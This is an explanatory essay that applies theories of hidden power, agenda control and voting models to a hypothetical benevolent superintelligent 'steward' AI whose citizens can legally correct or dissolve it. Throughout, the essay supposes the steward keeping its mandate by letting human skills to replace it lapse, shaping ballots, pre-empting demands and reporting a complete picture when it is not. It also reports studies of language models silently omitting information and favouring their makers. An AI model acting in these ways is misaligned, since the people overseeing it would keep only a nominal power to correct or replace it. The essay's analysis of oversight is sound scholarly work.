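# Agenda Control and the Shaping of Wants as Hidden Power over Human Oversight of a Governing AI

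## What is hidden power, and what are correction rights over a governing AI?

Hidden power, in political theory, is the ability to get one's way without an open contest. A ruler can do this by keeping an issue from coming up for decision, or by shaping what people want so that they don't wish to raise it. American political scientists and sociologists developed much of the idea between the 1950s and the 1970s, while debating who really ran their cities. In *Power* (1974, second edition 2005), the British theorist Steven Lukes set out the version most students now learn, a scheme of three "dimensions" that other writers usually call the three faces of power.

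Some people hope that a very capable AI could govern well as long as people kept the legal right to overrule it. The scheme bears on this hope because such a right protects people only if they would use it when they had reason to. Hidden power can keep them from using the right even though they still legally hold it.

### The steward and the right to correct it

Suppose a superintelligent AI, one that outperforms any person or institution at nearly every intellectual task, governs a society. This AI, the steward, wants the people in its care to flourish, and by the usual measures (health, safety, income) it does better than any human government before it. The people hold correction rights, which are the legal powers to amend the steward, restrict what it may decide, replace it or dissolve it. The steward would obey if they used these rights.

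These assumptions rule out the familiar dangers of fraud and force, such as a steward forging a ballot or ignoring the result, which nobody needs a theory of hidden power to object to. The harder case is a right that remains legally valid but that nobody uses. Thirty years might pass without one vote to correct the steward, and the society would look the same from outside whether its people were content or powerless. They might be content because they have looked at how the steward governs and found nothing to change. Or they might be powerless because their complaints never reach a ballot or because they have lost the habit of forming them.

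*Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) describes a small version of this puzzle in New Haven, Connecticut, where a citizens' commission had never vetoed a proposal from the mayor, Richard Lee. Robert Dahl, a Yale political scientist who had studied the city, concluded from that record that the commission was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz answered that it might as plausibly show the reverse, a commission so powerful that Lee "ventured nothing it would find worth quarreling with". Political scientists use the term "anticipated reactions" for cases where people do not raise a matter because they expect a powerful party to oppose it, even though that party has done nothing. An unused correction right is working if the steward holds back plans that voters would reject, but not if voters hold back complaints because they expect the steward to defeat them.

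Citizens in this society may restrict or end the steward's mandate by majority vote. The steward has, for example, run the hospitals for ten years. It schedules the operating theatres, buys the drugs, sets the staffing and decides who needs a bed first. Waiting times are short and patients do well. Over the same period, people have lost the ability to run hospitals themselves. The old administrators have retired, the training courses have closed for lack of applicants, and the younger doctors have never seen a person draw up a ward roster. A majority could still end the mandate tomorrow, but nobody would know how to run the hospitals. Some citizens might want to pay for a reserve of human administrators, but the steward would rather spend the money on patients.

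### Winning the open dispute

The first face of power is winning when people openly disagree. Dahl devised his test for it in reply to two widely discussed books of the 1950s, both by sociologists. Floyd Hunter had studied Atlanta, a city of half a million people to which he gave a false name, and found that a small circle of leaders settled policy there. C. Wright Mills had described a "power elite" at the head of the whole country. Dahl complained in 1958 that neither had seriously examined a set of actual decisions. According to Lukes, Dahl wanted anyone who claimed that an elite ruled to define clearly who belonged to it, examine a fair sample of important decisions in which its preferences ran against those of other groups, and prove that it regularly got its way in them.

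Dahl applied the method in *Who Governs?* (1961), which studied urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven. According to *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of the book, he used interviews and public records to try to identify everyone who took part in decisions on these issues between 1955 and 1959. For each decision, he recorded who had proposed the alternative that won, who had vetoed someone else's proposal, and whose proposal had failed. He counted these as successes and defeats, and ranked the people with the largest share of all the successes as the most influential.

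Different people prevailed in different areas, a result political scientists call pluralist. In the sociologist G. William Domhoff's summary of the findings, the mayor and his aides started the new programmes and then sold them to business, Yale and the public, while businessmen could often block what hurt them but seldom started anything. Dahl did find inequalities, but they were "dispersed", meaning that no group held every kind of resource. Domhoff disputes this picture. He argues from a later study of the overlapping boards of the city's businesses and law firms that its economic notables shaped and pushed for the urban renewal programme. If he is right, counting who formally proposed what can miss a good deal of power even in open politics.

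Dahl's view of power was broader than his tally. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, points out that the critics focused on one of six working measures of influence in the book, that Dahl and Charles Lindblom had written about control of the agenda as early as 1953, and that Dahl once showed how to derive some 14,000 types of influence. "First face" is therefore better read as the name of Dahl's test than as a summary of his views.

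The test is easy to apply in the hospital case because anyone can see what each side wanted and which side won. A citizens' group puts forward a bill to train two thousand people to run hospitals and give them one hospital in ten to practise on. The steward argues in public that the same money would save more lives if it went to treatment, and the bill is voted down. Dahl would still want to see the steward win such disputes regularly before calling it a ruling power.

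### Keeping the matter from a vote

In 1960, E. E. Schattschneider, another American political scientist, had supplied the main idea behind the second face. He wrote that every form of political organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others, because "organization is the mobilization of bias". The phrase refers to the accepted habits, values and procedures, or "rules of the game", that consistently help some groups and issues and leave out others. The bias usually benefits a minority, but Bachrach and Baratz noted that it can also favour a clear majority, as they said opponents of the Vietnam war had discovered.

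Bachrach and Baratz argued in 1962 that Dahl had looked for power only where somebody made a decision. In their view, a person also exercises power over others by sustaining values and practices that confine politics to questions harmless to that person. They pointed out that Dahl himself had reported that New Haven's leading businessmen cared most about stopping tax increases, and that their best means of doing so were the mayor and the Board of Finance. Yet he examined neither the Board's decisions nor their effect on the public schools, although education was one of his three issues. Limits on school spending may have been in place before the decisions he counted were made.

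Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, named this mechanism nondecision-making. It occurs when dominant values, accepted rules, existing power relations and the instruments of force, "singly or in combination", prevent grievances from growing into issues that call for a decision. Their example came from "Springdale", a small American town studied by Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman. The school administrators there had serious grievances, but they kept quiet because they knew that the town held to rural values, that it settled all its business by unanimous vote, and that people without professional training filled its leading posts. No one had ruled against the administrators on the matter, and the town's leaders may not have known about their grievances.

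Critics objected that nobody can observe something that does not happen. Bachrach and Baratz replied in 1963 that even if the missing decision is not observable, the grievance is, and so are the rules and values that suppress it. In their 1970 book, they went further and defined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Such a decision may stop a demand before anyone voices it, keep it covert, block it before it reaches the people who could decide, or defeat it while officials carry it out. This definition made the idea easier to study, and Matthew Crenson's book on air pollution in American cities is the best-known attempt to do so. It fitted Springdale less well, because the only people there who had decided anything against the schoolmen were the schoolmen themselves.

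In the hospital case, the second face of power can operate without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose the law lets any citizen propose a measure but requires a cost estimate with it, and only the steward can now estimate the cost of a change to the hospitals. Suppose too that the ballot has room for ten measures a year, and that the steward, whom everyone trusts with the job, ranks the proposals by how much good they would do. A proposal to keep spare administrators for a system that already works ranks four hundredth every year. A few old nurses and retired managers are uneasy and say so to each other, but they let it drop because they know what the figures will show. This is agenda control, influence over which questions and options come up for public discussion or decision. It leaves evidence, since an interviewer who talked to those nurses would hear the grievance.

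### Leaving nothing to object to

Bachrach and Baratz held in 1970 that where there is no conflict, open or covert, we must presume that people agree. They conceded that nobody could establish by observation whether such agreement was genuine, and suggested that the problem might be one for a philosopher. Lukes took up the problem in 1974. He argued that someone who can make others act against their wishes has power over them, but so does someone who shapes their wishes, and that the "most effective and insidious use of power" is to keep conflict from arising at all. People may accept their place because they can imagine no other, because it seems natural and unchangeable, or because they have come to value it. Lukes thought that control of information, the mass media and ordinary upbringing could shape people's wishes without brainwashing, and without any individual having planned the result.

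In 1958, before any of his critics, Dahl granted that an elite might influence attitudes so deeply that "a kind of false consensus" would exist. He thought that only a study of concrete decisions could confirm this, but such a study is poorly suited to issues on which nobody asks for a decision.

Lukes's third face of power depends on two further ideas, latent conflict and real interests. Latent conflict is a clash between the interests of the powerful and those of other people, who may not be aware of it. Real interests are what people would want if they could choose free of the influence of the powerful. Without some such standard, the claim that a ruler has distorted people's wants would mean only that something shaped those wants, which is true of all wants.

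| Face of power | What counts as conflict | What counts as an interest | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: winning open conflicts (Dahl) | Open disagreement over a decision | The policies people openly back | A record of who won and who lost |
| Second: keeping issues from decision (Bachrach and Baratz) | Open or covert disagreement, including over matters that never became issues | Those policies, and the grievances that politics shuts out | Grievances that an investigator can find, and the rules, values or acts that stopped them |
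| Third: shaping wants (Lukes) | All of these, and latent conflict | All of these, and real interests | Testable hypotheses about what people would want without the influence |

Under the third face of power, nobody in the hospital case minds the arrangement. Students never think of learning to run a hospital, nurses have no misgivings to hide, and the right to end the mandate is still in the statute book but forgotten. But a society that had debated the matter and sensibly decided that spare administrators were a waste of money might look the same ten years later. How anyone could tell the two societies apart is the hardest dispute Lukes left unresolved.

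One of his later corrections matters a good deal for a well-meaning ruler. In 1974 he had defined exercising power as affecting people contrary to their interests, so a steward whose influence did only good would have exercised none. In 2005 he called this a mistake. Power is a capacity, which its holder may never need to use, and one can be powerful by advancing other people's interests; domination is only one form of it. He also admitted that he had treated each party as having a single set of interests, when people's interests are many and conflict with each other. The citizens in the example have an interest both in good hospitals and in being able to dismiss whoever runs them.

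Bachrach and Baratz had used the word "power" more narrowly, for compliance under threat. A good steward would seldom threaten anyone, so in their terms it would mostly have authority, which means that people comply because a demand is reasonable by their own values. They need not have heard the reasons, as long as somebody could give them. If people believe that such reasons exist when they do not, the authority is "false". Few people could follow a superintelligent ruler's reasons well enough to know whether its authority was genuine or false.

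### The scheme carried over to AI

Dahl, Lukes and the rest were writing about power held by people and human institutions. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some advanced AI systems are no longer only instruments through which institutions exercise power, but have become de facto centres of power themselves. The steward is an extreme case of such a system.

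Liu (2018), in *The Power Structure of Artificial Intelligence*, had already connected AI's power to Lukes's three faces of power. Liu distinguishes three levels at which AI exerts power: it displaces everyday decisions, it alters the path of a society's development and with it people's rights and values, and it may threaten humanity's existence. Liu says these levels map only roughly onto the three faces. The fit is loose because the levels rise with how much is at stake, whereas the faces differ in how the powerful get their way. Liu also argues that AI tends to make people feel inferior and to wear down the means by which they check power, which bears more directly on correction rights.

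Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, propose a fourth face of power, though Baldwin mentions that some scholars had already credited a fourth face to the French philosopher Michel Foucault. Tumin and Edelmann argue that accounts of the three older faces all assumed that human institutions create the setting in which people form wants and make decisions, and that this setting changes at human speed. An AI system can forecast what is likely to happen and shape the information and options that people will meet, which they call anticipatory influence. This becomes "pre-emptive power" once the system, alone or closely coupled with human decision-makers, can also act on the forecast, so that many possible futures are ruled out before anyone makes a visible decision. In one of their examples, a hospital's predictive model determines which patients appear as high-risk on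 a clinician's screen, and so whom the clinician thinks about first.

This is an issues paper written for discussion, and it offers a vocabulary but no case study to test it. Much of what it describes is the second face of power, agenda control, at machine speed, since whoever chooses what appears on the screen sets an agenda. The newer part is that the steward can act before a demand forms. Suppose it forecasts that in three years hospital staff will start asking for wards under human management, mostly because the night shifts have become lonely. If it changes the shifts now, the demand never forms. The steward has silenced nobody and has given the staff something they would have liked, but the question of who else could run the hospitals does not come up.

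## How can an issue stay off the agenda when nobody forbids it?

Bachrach and Baratz describe four points at which a demand can be stopped: before anyone voices it, while it is still covert, on its way to the people who could decide, and during implementation. A demand stops at the first point when the steward improves the night shifts before anyone asks for human-run wards. People may stop a demand without knowing it, because in this account, which Lukes quotes, supporting the established political process tends to have that effect.

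### The hospital demand at the four stopping points

At the first point, the steward acts as an adviser. A nurse who finds the night shift lonely mentions it to the steward, which she talks to all day, and it finds her a shift among friends. Under human managers, she might have told a union representative, who would have heard the same from nine others and begun to question how the place was run. People already take some political matters to AI in private. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) classified 4.30 million conversations between people and AI systems. Political content appeared in 3.9% of them, and in these people asked for information or help with a document far more often than they stated an opinion. Zu concludes that such conversations absorb routine political demand, and that people use them to express opinions when a major event makes the stakes clear.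 We cannot tell from the data whether the same people would otherwise have gone to a neighbour or a councillor, so any loss of public complaint is still a guess.

At the second point, people have a grievance but share it only with friends, as the old nurses and retired managers do. Suppose one of the managers asks the steward whether a campaign could succeed. The steward answers truthfully that a reserve of administrators would lead to deaths and that few voters would back it, so the manager gives up. Forty other people ask the same question that year and get the same answer, and none of them knows about the rest. If each had asked a different friend instead, a few would have received worse advice and started a campaign.

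The third point comes when a group does form and must get its proposal onto the ballot. The steward helps with the drafting and asks the members what bothers them. They mention unexplained decisions and worry about what would happen if the steward failed. The steward suggests putting a human guide on every ward, which would cost less than training administrators and please more voters. The group gladly agrees and the measure passes, but the text no longer addresses who could take over. The steward's own forecasts had also made the original idea look hopeless. The steward has therefore influenced which option people vote on, and formal models of voting show how much that can matter.

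Suppose instead that the original training bill passes. The steward has to implement it, which includes choosing the hospitals where the trainees will practise and deciding how much risk to allow. To protect patients, it picks the quietest hospitals and steps in whenever a trainee is about to make a serious mistake. Five years later, the steward has complied with every clause of the law, but none of the trainees has run a hospital through a crisis. It then reports, accurately, that the scheme costs more and treats patients slightly less well.

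In most governments, different people do these jobs. The budget office may be at odds with the ministry, and a newspaper may be willing to embarrass both. If four separate bodies each stopped half of all demands at random, only one demand in sixteen would get through, but a group that tried eleven times would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. If the same judgement decided the outcome at all four points, half of all demands would get through, and the rest would fail however often people tried. A steward could therefore be much more responsive than a human bureaucracy and still shut out one kind of demand completely. An obvious candidate is the demand for people who could replace it.

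### Why Gary waited thirteen years

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson asked why many American cities had never made a political issue of their dirty air. According to Lukes, Crenson first showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the social make-up of the population could fully explain the differences between cities.

He then compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana that had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, while Gary did nothing until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, and the city had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation when it acted.

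Crenson found that US Steel had hardly intervened. For a long time its reputation for power was enough to keep anyone from raising the issue of air pollution. When campaigners did raise it, the company's executives would agree that it was terrible and then do nothing for or against a law. One campaigner thought this evasiveness had been decisive and told Crenson, "If only there had been a fight, then something might have been accomplished!" The issue finally emerged largely because of the threat of state or federal action. Even then, Crenson argued, the company influenced the content of the law without acting on it.

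Crenson tested his explanation on interviews with political leaders in 51 cities, because comparing two cities that differed in both industry and party organisation could not show which difference mattered. Pollution tended not to become a major issue where industry had a reputation for power, and was probably less likely to become one where industry kept silent about it. A strong party organisation also held the issue back, since clean air gave party machines few specific favours to trade. But where industry had a strong reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances, because the party could use the issue to bargain for industry's influence. Crenson also pointed out that the costs of cleaner air fall on a few firms, which therefore resist hard, while the benefits are spread so thinly that few people fight for them.

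The interviews leave cause and effect unclear. Leaders might have called a company powerful because they had never seen anyone challenge it, so the silence could explain the reputation. The comparison of Gary with East Chicago is less open to this doubt, because US Steel dominated Gary regardless of what anyone said in an interview.

Two of Dahl's defenders objected to this line of research. Nelson Polsby argued that infinitely many things fail to happen in any city, and that outsiders should not choose which of them the residents ought to have cared about. Raymond Wolfinger added that if people do not behave as a theory of their interests predicts, either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and nobody can tell which. Lukes replied that Crenson could support his claim about what would otherwise have happened, because people would presumably rather not breathe poison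 and similar people in a neighboring city had acted against it, provided that cleaner air would not have meant losing jobs. That condition matters a great deal in a steel town like Gary. If residents believed that a clean-air law would close the mill, some of their silence was a choice to keep jobs over getting cleaner air.

The hospital case is harder than Gary on both counts. Spare administrators cost money that could treat patients, so we cannot presume that people would want them if they thought about it. Crenson's argument also relied on comparing Gary with neighbouring East Chicago, where similar people under a different ruler raised the question in 1949. A society in which one steward runs every hospital has no such neighbour for comparison.

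### Giving up before anyone objects

Crenson's explanation of Gary relies on anticipated reactions, a phrase Bachrach and Baratz took in 1963 from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. The mayor might have been holding back in their New Haven example, whereas in Gary the weaker side held back.

In a footnote, Bachrach and Baratz added a "rule of misanticipated reactions". Someone may grudgingly do what he thinks another person wants, then learn that he misread that person or that he would not have been punished for refusing. This could easily happen under a well-meaning steward. The nurses might assume that it would resist a human-run ward when it would have granted one on request. A steward that forecast well enough to know of their mistake could correct it, but only by bringing up a ward that it considers a waste of money.

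People may also not raise an issue because of what they expect to happen if they do. They may keep quiet about a company that employs most of their town because it could do the town great harm. The steward would threaten nobody, but its reputation would rest on having been right for ten years, so people might expect to be proved wrong if they objected. A person who expects punishment still has a grievance and hides it, whereas a person who expects to be proved wrong may start to doubt that the grievance is real. Lukes similarly writes, in a 2025 preface to his book published by Circus Bazaar, that people who censor themselves to avoid trouble can come to accept and even embrace the limits they observe. In this way, the second face of power can lead to the third.

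Open disagreement would help against both kinds of silence. When the steward argues publicly against the training bill, as it did in the first version of the hospital case, people learn that the issue exists and how many of them care about it. If the steward listened kindly to every complaint and took no position, its critics would have no opponent to argue with, as happened to critics of US Steel's air pollution in Gary.

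### Burying an issue under other issues

The same preface describes a way of controlling the agenda that Lukes calls nearly the opposite of sidelining awkward issues. Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon had recommended that Trump's side "flood the zone", and Lukes sees the early weeks of the second Trump administration as an example. Within days, the administration fired inspectors general, granted sweeping clemency to defendants from the attack on the Capitol and moved to end birthright citizenship. Just as the opposition hoped for a pause, news broke of a freeze on trillions of dollars in federal grants and loans. Lukes calls this "demobilization through chaos". He argues that the content of the flood matters little, because it works by continually distracting people, and they cannot deliberate together unless they can attend to the same thing for a while.

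Lukes interprets events this way but does not measure how much opposition the flood prevented. Crenson's data on 51 cities give some indirect support to the idea that issues compete. Where business and industrial development was a local concern, dirty air tended to be ignored. Crenson thought that civic activists who promoted one issue could unintentionally push other issues off the agenda.

A conscientious steward could flood the public by consulting it too often. Suppose it drops the limit of ten measures a year, as critics had asked, and puts every important question to a vote. It now holds forty consultations a week, each with a clear briefing, and most of them affect somebody's life. The renewal of the hospital mandate, which the old limit kept off the ballot, is number thirty-one. Anyone may read about it, but hardly anyone does, so most voters still never consider it.

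### How far can attention be moved?

Salience is how much attention an issue gets and how important people think it is. The modern study of salience began with a 1972 article by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw and has continued for more than fifty years, according to poltextLAB's *Agenda-setting studies in public policy in the age of AI* (2026). During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared the answers with the news those voters could see. The voters ranked the issues in almost exactly the same order as the news coverage did. But this match doesn't show whether the news shaped the voters' priorities or followed them, since editors also cover what their readers already care about.

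Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White dealt with this problem in 2017 by randomizing when news articles appeared. Small groups drawn from 48 mostly small American media outlets agreed to publish articles on a chosen subject, such as immigration or jobs, in whichever of two weeks the researchers picked at random. Twitter posts about the broad policy area rose by roughly a tenth over the week of publication. That was some 13,000 extra posts, or about 63% of one normal day's volume. Opinion in the posts also moved about two percentage points towards the position of the articles. A handful of small publications acting together could thus change what a noticeable number of people discussed across the country. The experiment measured what people posted, which is quite different from what they would demand of a government.

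The best recent evidence on automated selection comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment run on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023 without the company's help. The researchers paid American users to spend about seven weeks on one of two feeds, chosen at random. One showed recent posts from accounts the user followed, in chronological order. The other was X's default, in which an algorithm reorders posts and adds some from other accounts. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

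| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant at the 5% level, and none in the right column are. The first row is the most relevant to agenda control. The share of priorities that matched the Republican list (inflation, immigration and crime) rose from 37.8% to 42.5%. On a combined measure, priorities shifted by 0.11 standard deviations, which is small, with a confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.20. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change in either direction.

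Gauthier and colleagues also found that posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the algorithmic one, which had a larger share of posts from political activists and entertainers. Users began to follow conservative activists after switching the algorithm on, while those who switched it off kept following the accounts they already had. The researchers think this helps explain why an earlier study found no detectable effect on political attitudes when it switched off Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms during the 2020 election. They concede that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the study did not measure.

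If they are right, citizens with correction rights could still misjudge a steward's influence. Suspecting that it was guiding their attention, they might switch off its news service for seven weeks, poll everyone and find no change. They could wrongly conclude that the service had never influenced them, when it had already changed their habits and those habits had lasted. The size of the effect on X is a less reliable guide to a steward's influence. A steward's effect could be larger, because X's users had other sources of news and a steward might have few competitors. It could also be smaller, because X's algorithm promoted posts that drew far more likes and comments, and a steward that cared about people's welfare might choose quite differently.

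People who get their news from a machine may also become less likely to notice the same issues. Resendez, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Hey Google, What is in the News*, surveyed 352 people in the Netherlands over seven days about the country's most important issues. The results did not support the study's hypotheses about how voice assistants such as Google Assistant affect which issues their users consider important. But people who got news through assistants were less likely to agree on the top issues than people who used social media or news websites. The researchers had not predicted this pattern and the sample was small, so the finding needs repeating. It would matter at the second stopping point, because a private grievance becomes a public issue only when enough people notice the same thing at about the same time.

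Attention is probably easiest to steer where people know least. In an experiment on ranked-choice voting, which most Americans know little about, *AI-Supported Information Seeking* reports that biased search results strongly affected attitudes, and that people who had encountered ranked-choice voting before were harder to influence. The citizens in the hospital case have lost the protection of prior experience, since none of the younger ones has ever seen people run a hospital.

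### Noticing what an AI leaves out

People can look for what is missing from the list a feed shows them, but a chatbot's answer reads as if it were complete. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, tried to measure silent omission in 14 language models from Western countries, China and Russia. They used more than 156,000 answers to the request "Tell me about [name]", covering 2,371 political figures and the six official languages of the United Nations.

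Open refusals were easy to count and made up 3.3% of the answers. Omissions were harder to measure because there is no neutral list of what an answer should contain, so the researchers compared the models' answers with each other. If at least 80% of the models mentioned, for example, that a person had committed a certain kind of crime, the researchers classed a model's failure to mention it as "soft censorship". By this test, GPT-4o left out at least one such crime for 9% of the 310 figures from one group of developed countries about whom the models agreed.

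Noels and colleagues say their results on omission are not clear-cut. Models that gave shorter answers tended to omit more, which may reflect only their brevity. For people born in China, the models agreed on a crime in only 9 of 57 cases, too few to separate censorship from disagreement. The models date from 2024, and most were Western, which could make the others look worse. The main problem with applying the method to a steward is that it detects an omission only when other models include the missing information. Where everyone relies on a single steward, there are no other models to compare it with.

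One alternative is to compare a model's written reasoning with its final answers, as *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) did in an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek. DeepSeek rarely refused openly, but its answers often left out material that appeared in its reasoning. It left out the most on politically sensitive questions, especially those that mentioned the Chinese government or included language that might mobilize people. This is close to what Bachrach and Baratz described, since the topic can still be discussed, but the part that might lead to action is missing. The method works only while a model writes down its reasoning and the writing reflects what it considered.

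A checker could also start from the source. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changed a single fact in a document and measured whether this lowered the probability a language model assigned to an existing summary. If it made no difference, the summary had probably left the fact out. The idea showed promise on 80 matched pairs of summaries. But once the study allowed for harmless changes of wording, the method scored only 0.59 to 0.62, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. So even with the full source, a checker using this method would do little better than chance.

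*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) offers reassuring evidence from 41,331 summaries of news articles by AI tools in three web browsers. On average, the source article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary, and the summaries were less politically biased and less negative than the articles, with less anger and fear. A summary's accuracy score covers only the sentences it contains, so a summary could score 100% and leave out the main point. Most readers would welcome the calmer tone, but some grievances become public issues because a news story makes people angry.

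Asking the AI whether it has left anything out may not reveal an omission. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' answers tended to favour the company that had built them, although under the published principles for Anthropic's Claude models, they should not privilege Anthropic's interests when helping people. This bias was probably unintended, and models sometimes denied it even when the overall pattern of their answers showed it. A steward might therefore sincerely but wrongly report that it had given the public a full picture of the hospitals.

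### What chatbots read before the 2026 midterms

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans said they got news from AI at least occasionally, and a February poll in which 39% of voters said they were likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections. During the US midterm elections that November, researchers could study which information AI systems gave voters.

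In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five AI models one simple question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the last 18 days of the campaign, collecting more than 15,750 answers. Each model first had to decide what was worth looking up, which the researchers call its first editorial decision. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%, while GPT and Gemini rarely looked for polls and concentrated on positions. About a quarter of the sources GPT cited were government websites, while more than half of Claude's were news. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when asked the same question on the same day.

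None of these models withheld a topic, but one would have presented the election to voters as a choice between policies and another as a question of who was winning. Because the models differed so much, anyone could detect one model's slant by comparing its answers with another's. Few voters probably use this safeguard, and it would not exist in a society with a single governing AI.

Other audits examined the quality of chatbots' sources. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites. Of 168 election answers from seven chatbots, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site that imitated a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. States United examined nearly 1,000 answers about voting in six states and found that ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election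 website in 39.4% of its responses, while Google's AI did so in 55.6%. Neither audit measured whether the answers changed which issues voters cared about.

Candidates soon learned to exploit the way chatbots search. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate in a Democratic primary for Missouri's legislature, found that a chatbot recommended his opponent because of her focus on small businesses, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). After he added material about himself to his campaign website, the chatbot recommended him instead. This is one anecdote, and chatbots can change their answers for other reasons. But the newspaper also reports a company's test in which new text on Wikipedia reached a chatbot's answers in about 12 minutes.

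This openness to outsiders worries people who study elections, since anyone with a website can try to get material into chatbots' answers. It also gives a neglected issue a way back onto the agenda, because a few retired managers could publish a page on how people used to run hospitals and expect chatbots to find it. The steward could find that page too, but it would have to weigh the page against ten years of its own staffing records and outcome reports, which are the only ones anyone has kept.

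## How much can whoever sets the agenda change the result of a free vote?

Suppose the retired managers win their campaign and the future of the hospital mandate goes to a vote. The ballot is secret, the count is honest, and the steward will obey the result. The steward keeps only one job, which looks clerical. It decides which options people compare, in what order, and what they get if they reject what it offers. Economists and political scientists have modeled this job mathematically, mostly since the 1970s, and in some of their models whoever holds it decides the result.

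### Three groups, three possible winners

Citizens can keep the mandate as it is (K), restrict it (R) or dissolve it (D). They fall into three groups of equal size. The first is satisfied and ranks the options K, R, D. The second wants human managers on some wards but would rather dissolve the mandate than leave it alone, so it ranks them R, D, K. The third wants a clean break but thinks a restricted steward would be the worst arrangement, so it ranks them D, K, R.

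In head-to-head votes, K beats R with the votes of the first and third groups, R beats D with those of the first and second, and D beats K with those of the second and third. Whatever this society chooses, two thirds of its citizens would prefer another option. Political scientists call this a voting cycle.

Now suppose the law prescribes two rounds, in which two options meet and the winner meets the third. If R meets D first, R wins and then loses to K. If K meets D first, D wins and then loses to R. If K meets R first, K wins and then loses to D. The option that enters last always wins, so a steward that wants to keep its mandate only has to schedule R against D in the first round. It could easily defend this order as a way to find out which change people like best and then ask whether they prefer it to what they have. New Zealand used this order when it voted on its flag in 2015 and 2016.

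### How far a chain of votes can lead

Cycles like the one among these three groups are normal once a policy has several parts, as McKelvey (1976) showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*. Each policy can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each question, such as how many hospitals the steward runs or how much money goes to training administrators. Every voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it.

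On a single dimension, there is no cycle, and the median voter's ideal, with half the voters wanting no more and half wanting no less, beats every alternative. With two dimensions, a policy is safe from defeat only if the voters' ideals balance around it, so that any line through it leaves at most half of them on either side. A few people changing their minds would usually upset that balance. By McKelvey's theorem, if no policy is safe, all policies belong to one cycle. Someone who controls the agenda can then lead voters from any policy to any other through a series of votes in which a majority honestly prefers each new policy to the last.

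The 1976 theorem assumed that voters judge policies by distance. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) relaxed this assumption, requiring only that preferences be continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Under these conditions, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other. The series can even end at a policy that everybody likes less than some available alternative.

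The setter needs enough rounds of voting to complete the path, and voters who consider only the two options in front of them. Most agendas would also lead to a less strange outcome. *Limits on Agenda Control*, by Feld, Grofman and Miller, found that a setter can move the outcome towards the centre of opinion much more easily than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end in the central area. Scholars also disagree about how often real electorates have cyclical preferences. The political scientist William Riker thought such cycles common enough to discredit the idea of a popular will, while Gerry Mackie argued that they hardly matter in practice. Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie greatly overstates his case, and finds no solid evidence that public deliberation has the benefits claimed for it here.

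### What people get if they vote no

An agenda setter can do well even without a voting cycle. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) describes an official who makes voters a single take-it-or-leave-it budget proposal. If they reject it, they get a fallback set by law. The official wants the largest budget that will pass. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind someone like a school superintendent, who "may quite sincerely believe" that the service is important to the community, and a well-meaning steward fits that description.

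Put the steward's hospital mandate on a scale from 0, where it decides nothing, to 100, where it decides everything. Each citizen has an ideal mandate and minds a departure from it equally in either direction. Call the median citizen's ideal *m* and the fallback *q*, and suppose *q* is below *m*. The steward proposes a larger mandate, *p*. Citizens whose ideal lies closer to *p* than to *q* vote yes, which means everyone above the halfway point, (*p* + *q*)/2. At least half the citizens have an ideal of *m* or more. So the proposal passes as long as the halfway point is no higher than *m*, if we let people who are indifferent vote yes:

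(*p* + *q*)/2 ≤ *m*, and therefore *p* ≤ 2*m* − *q*.

If the median citizen wants a mandate of 40 and the fallback is 0, the steward can pass 80. That is 40 points more than the median citizen wants and leaves them no better off than having no mandate. If the fallback is 30, the steward can pass only 50. The citizens hold the same opinions in both cases, and nobody deceives them. If the fallback is 40 or more, the steward can't pass anything larger than the fallback.

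The formula assumes that citizens dislike a budget that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. Romer and Rosenthal proved without this assumption that, as long as the fallback is below the budget the median voter wants, lowering the fallback never reduces the largest budget the setter can pass and may increase it.

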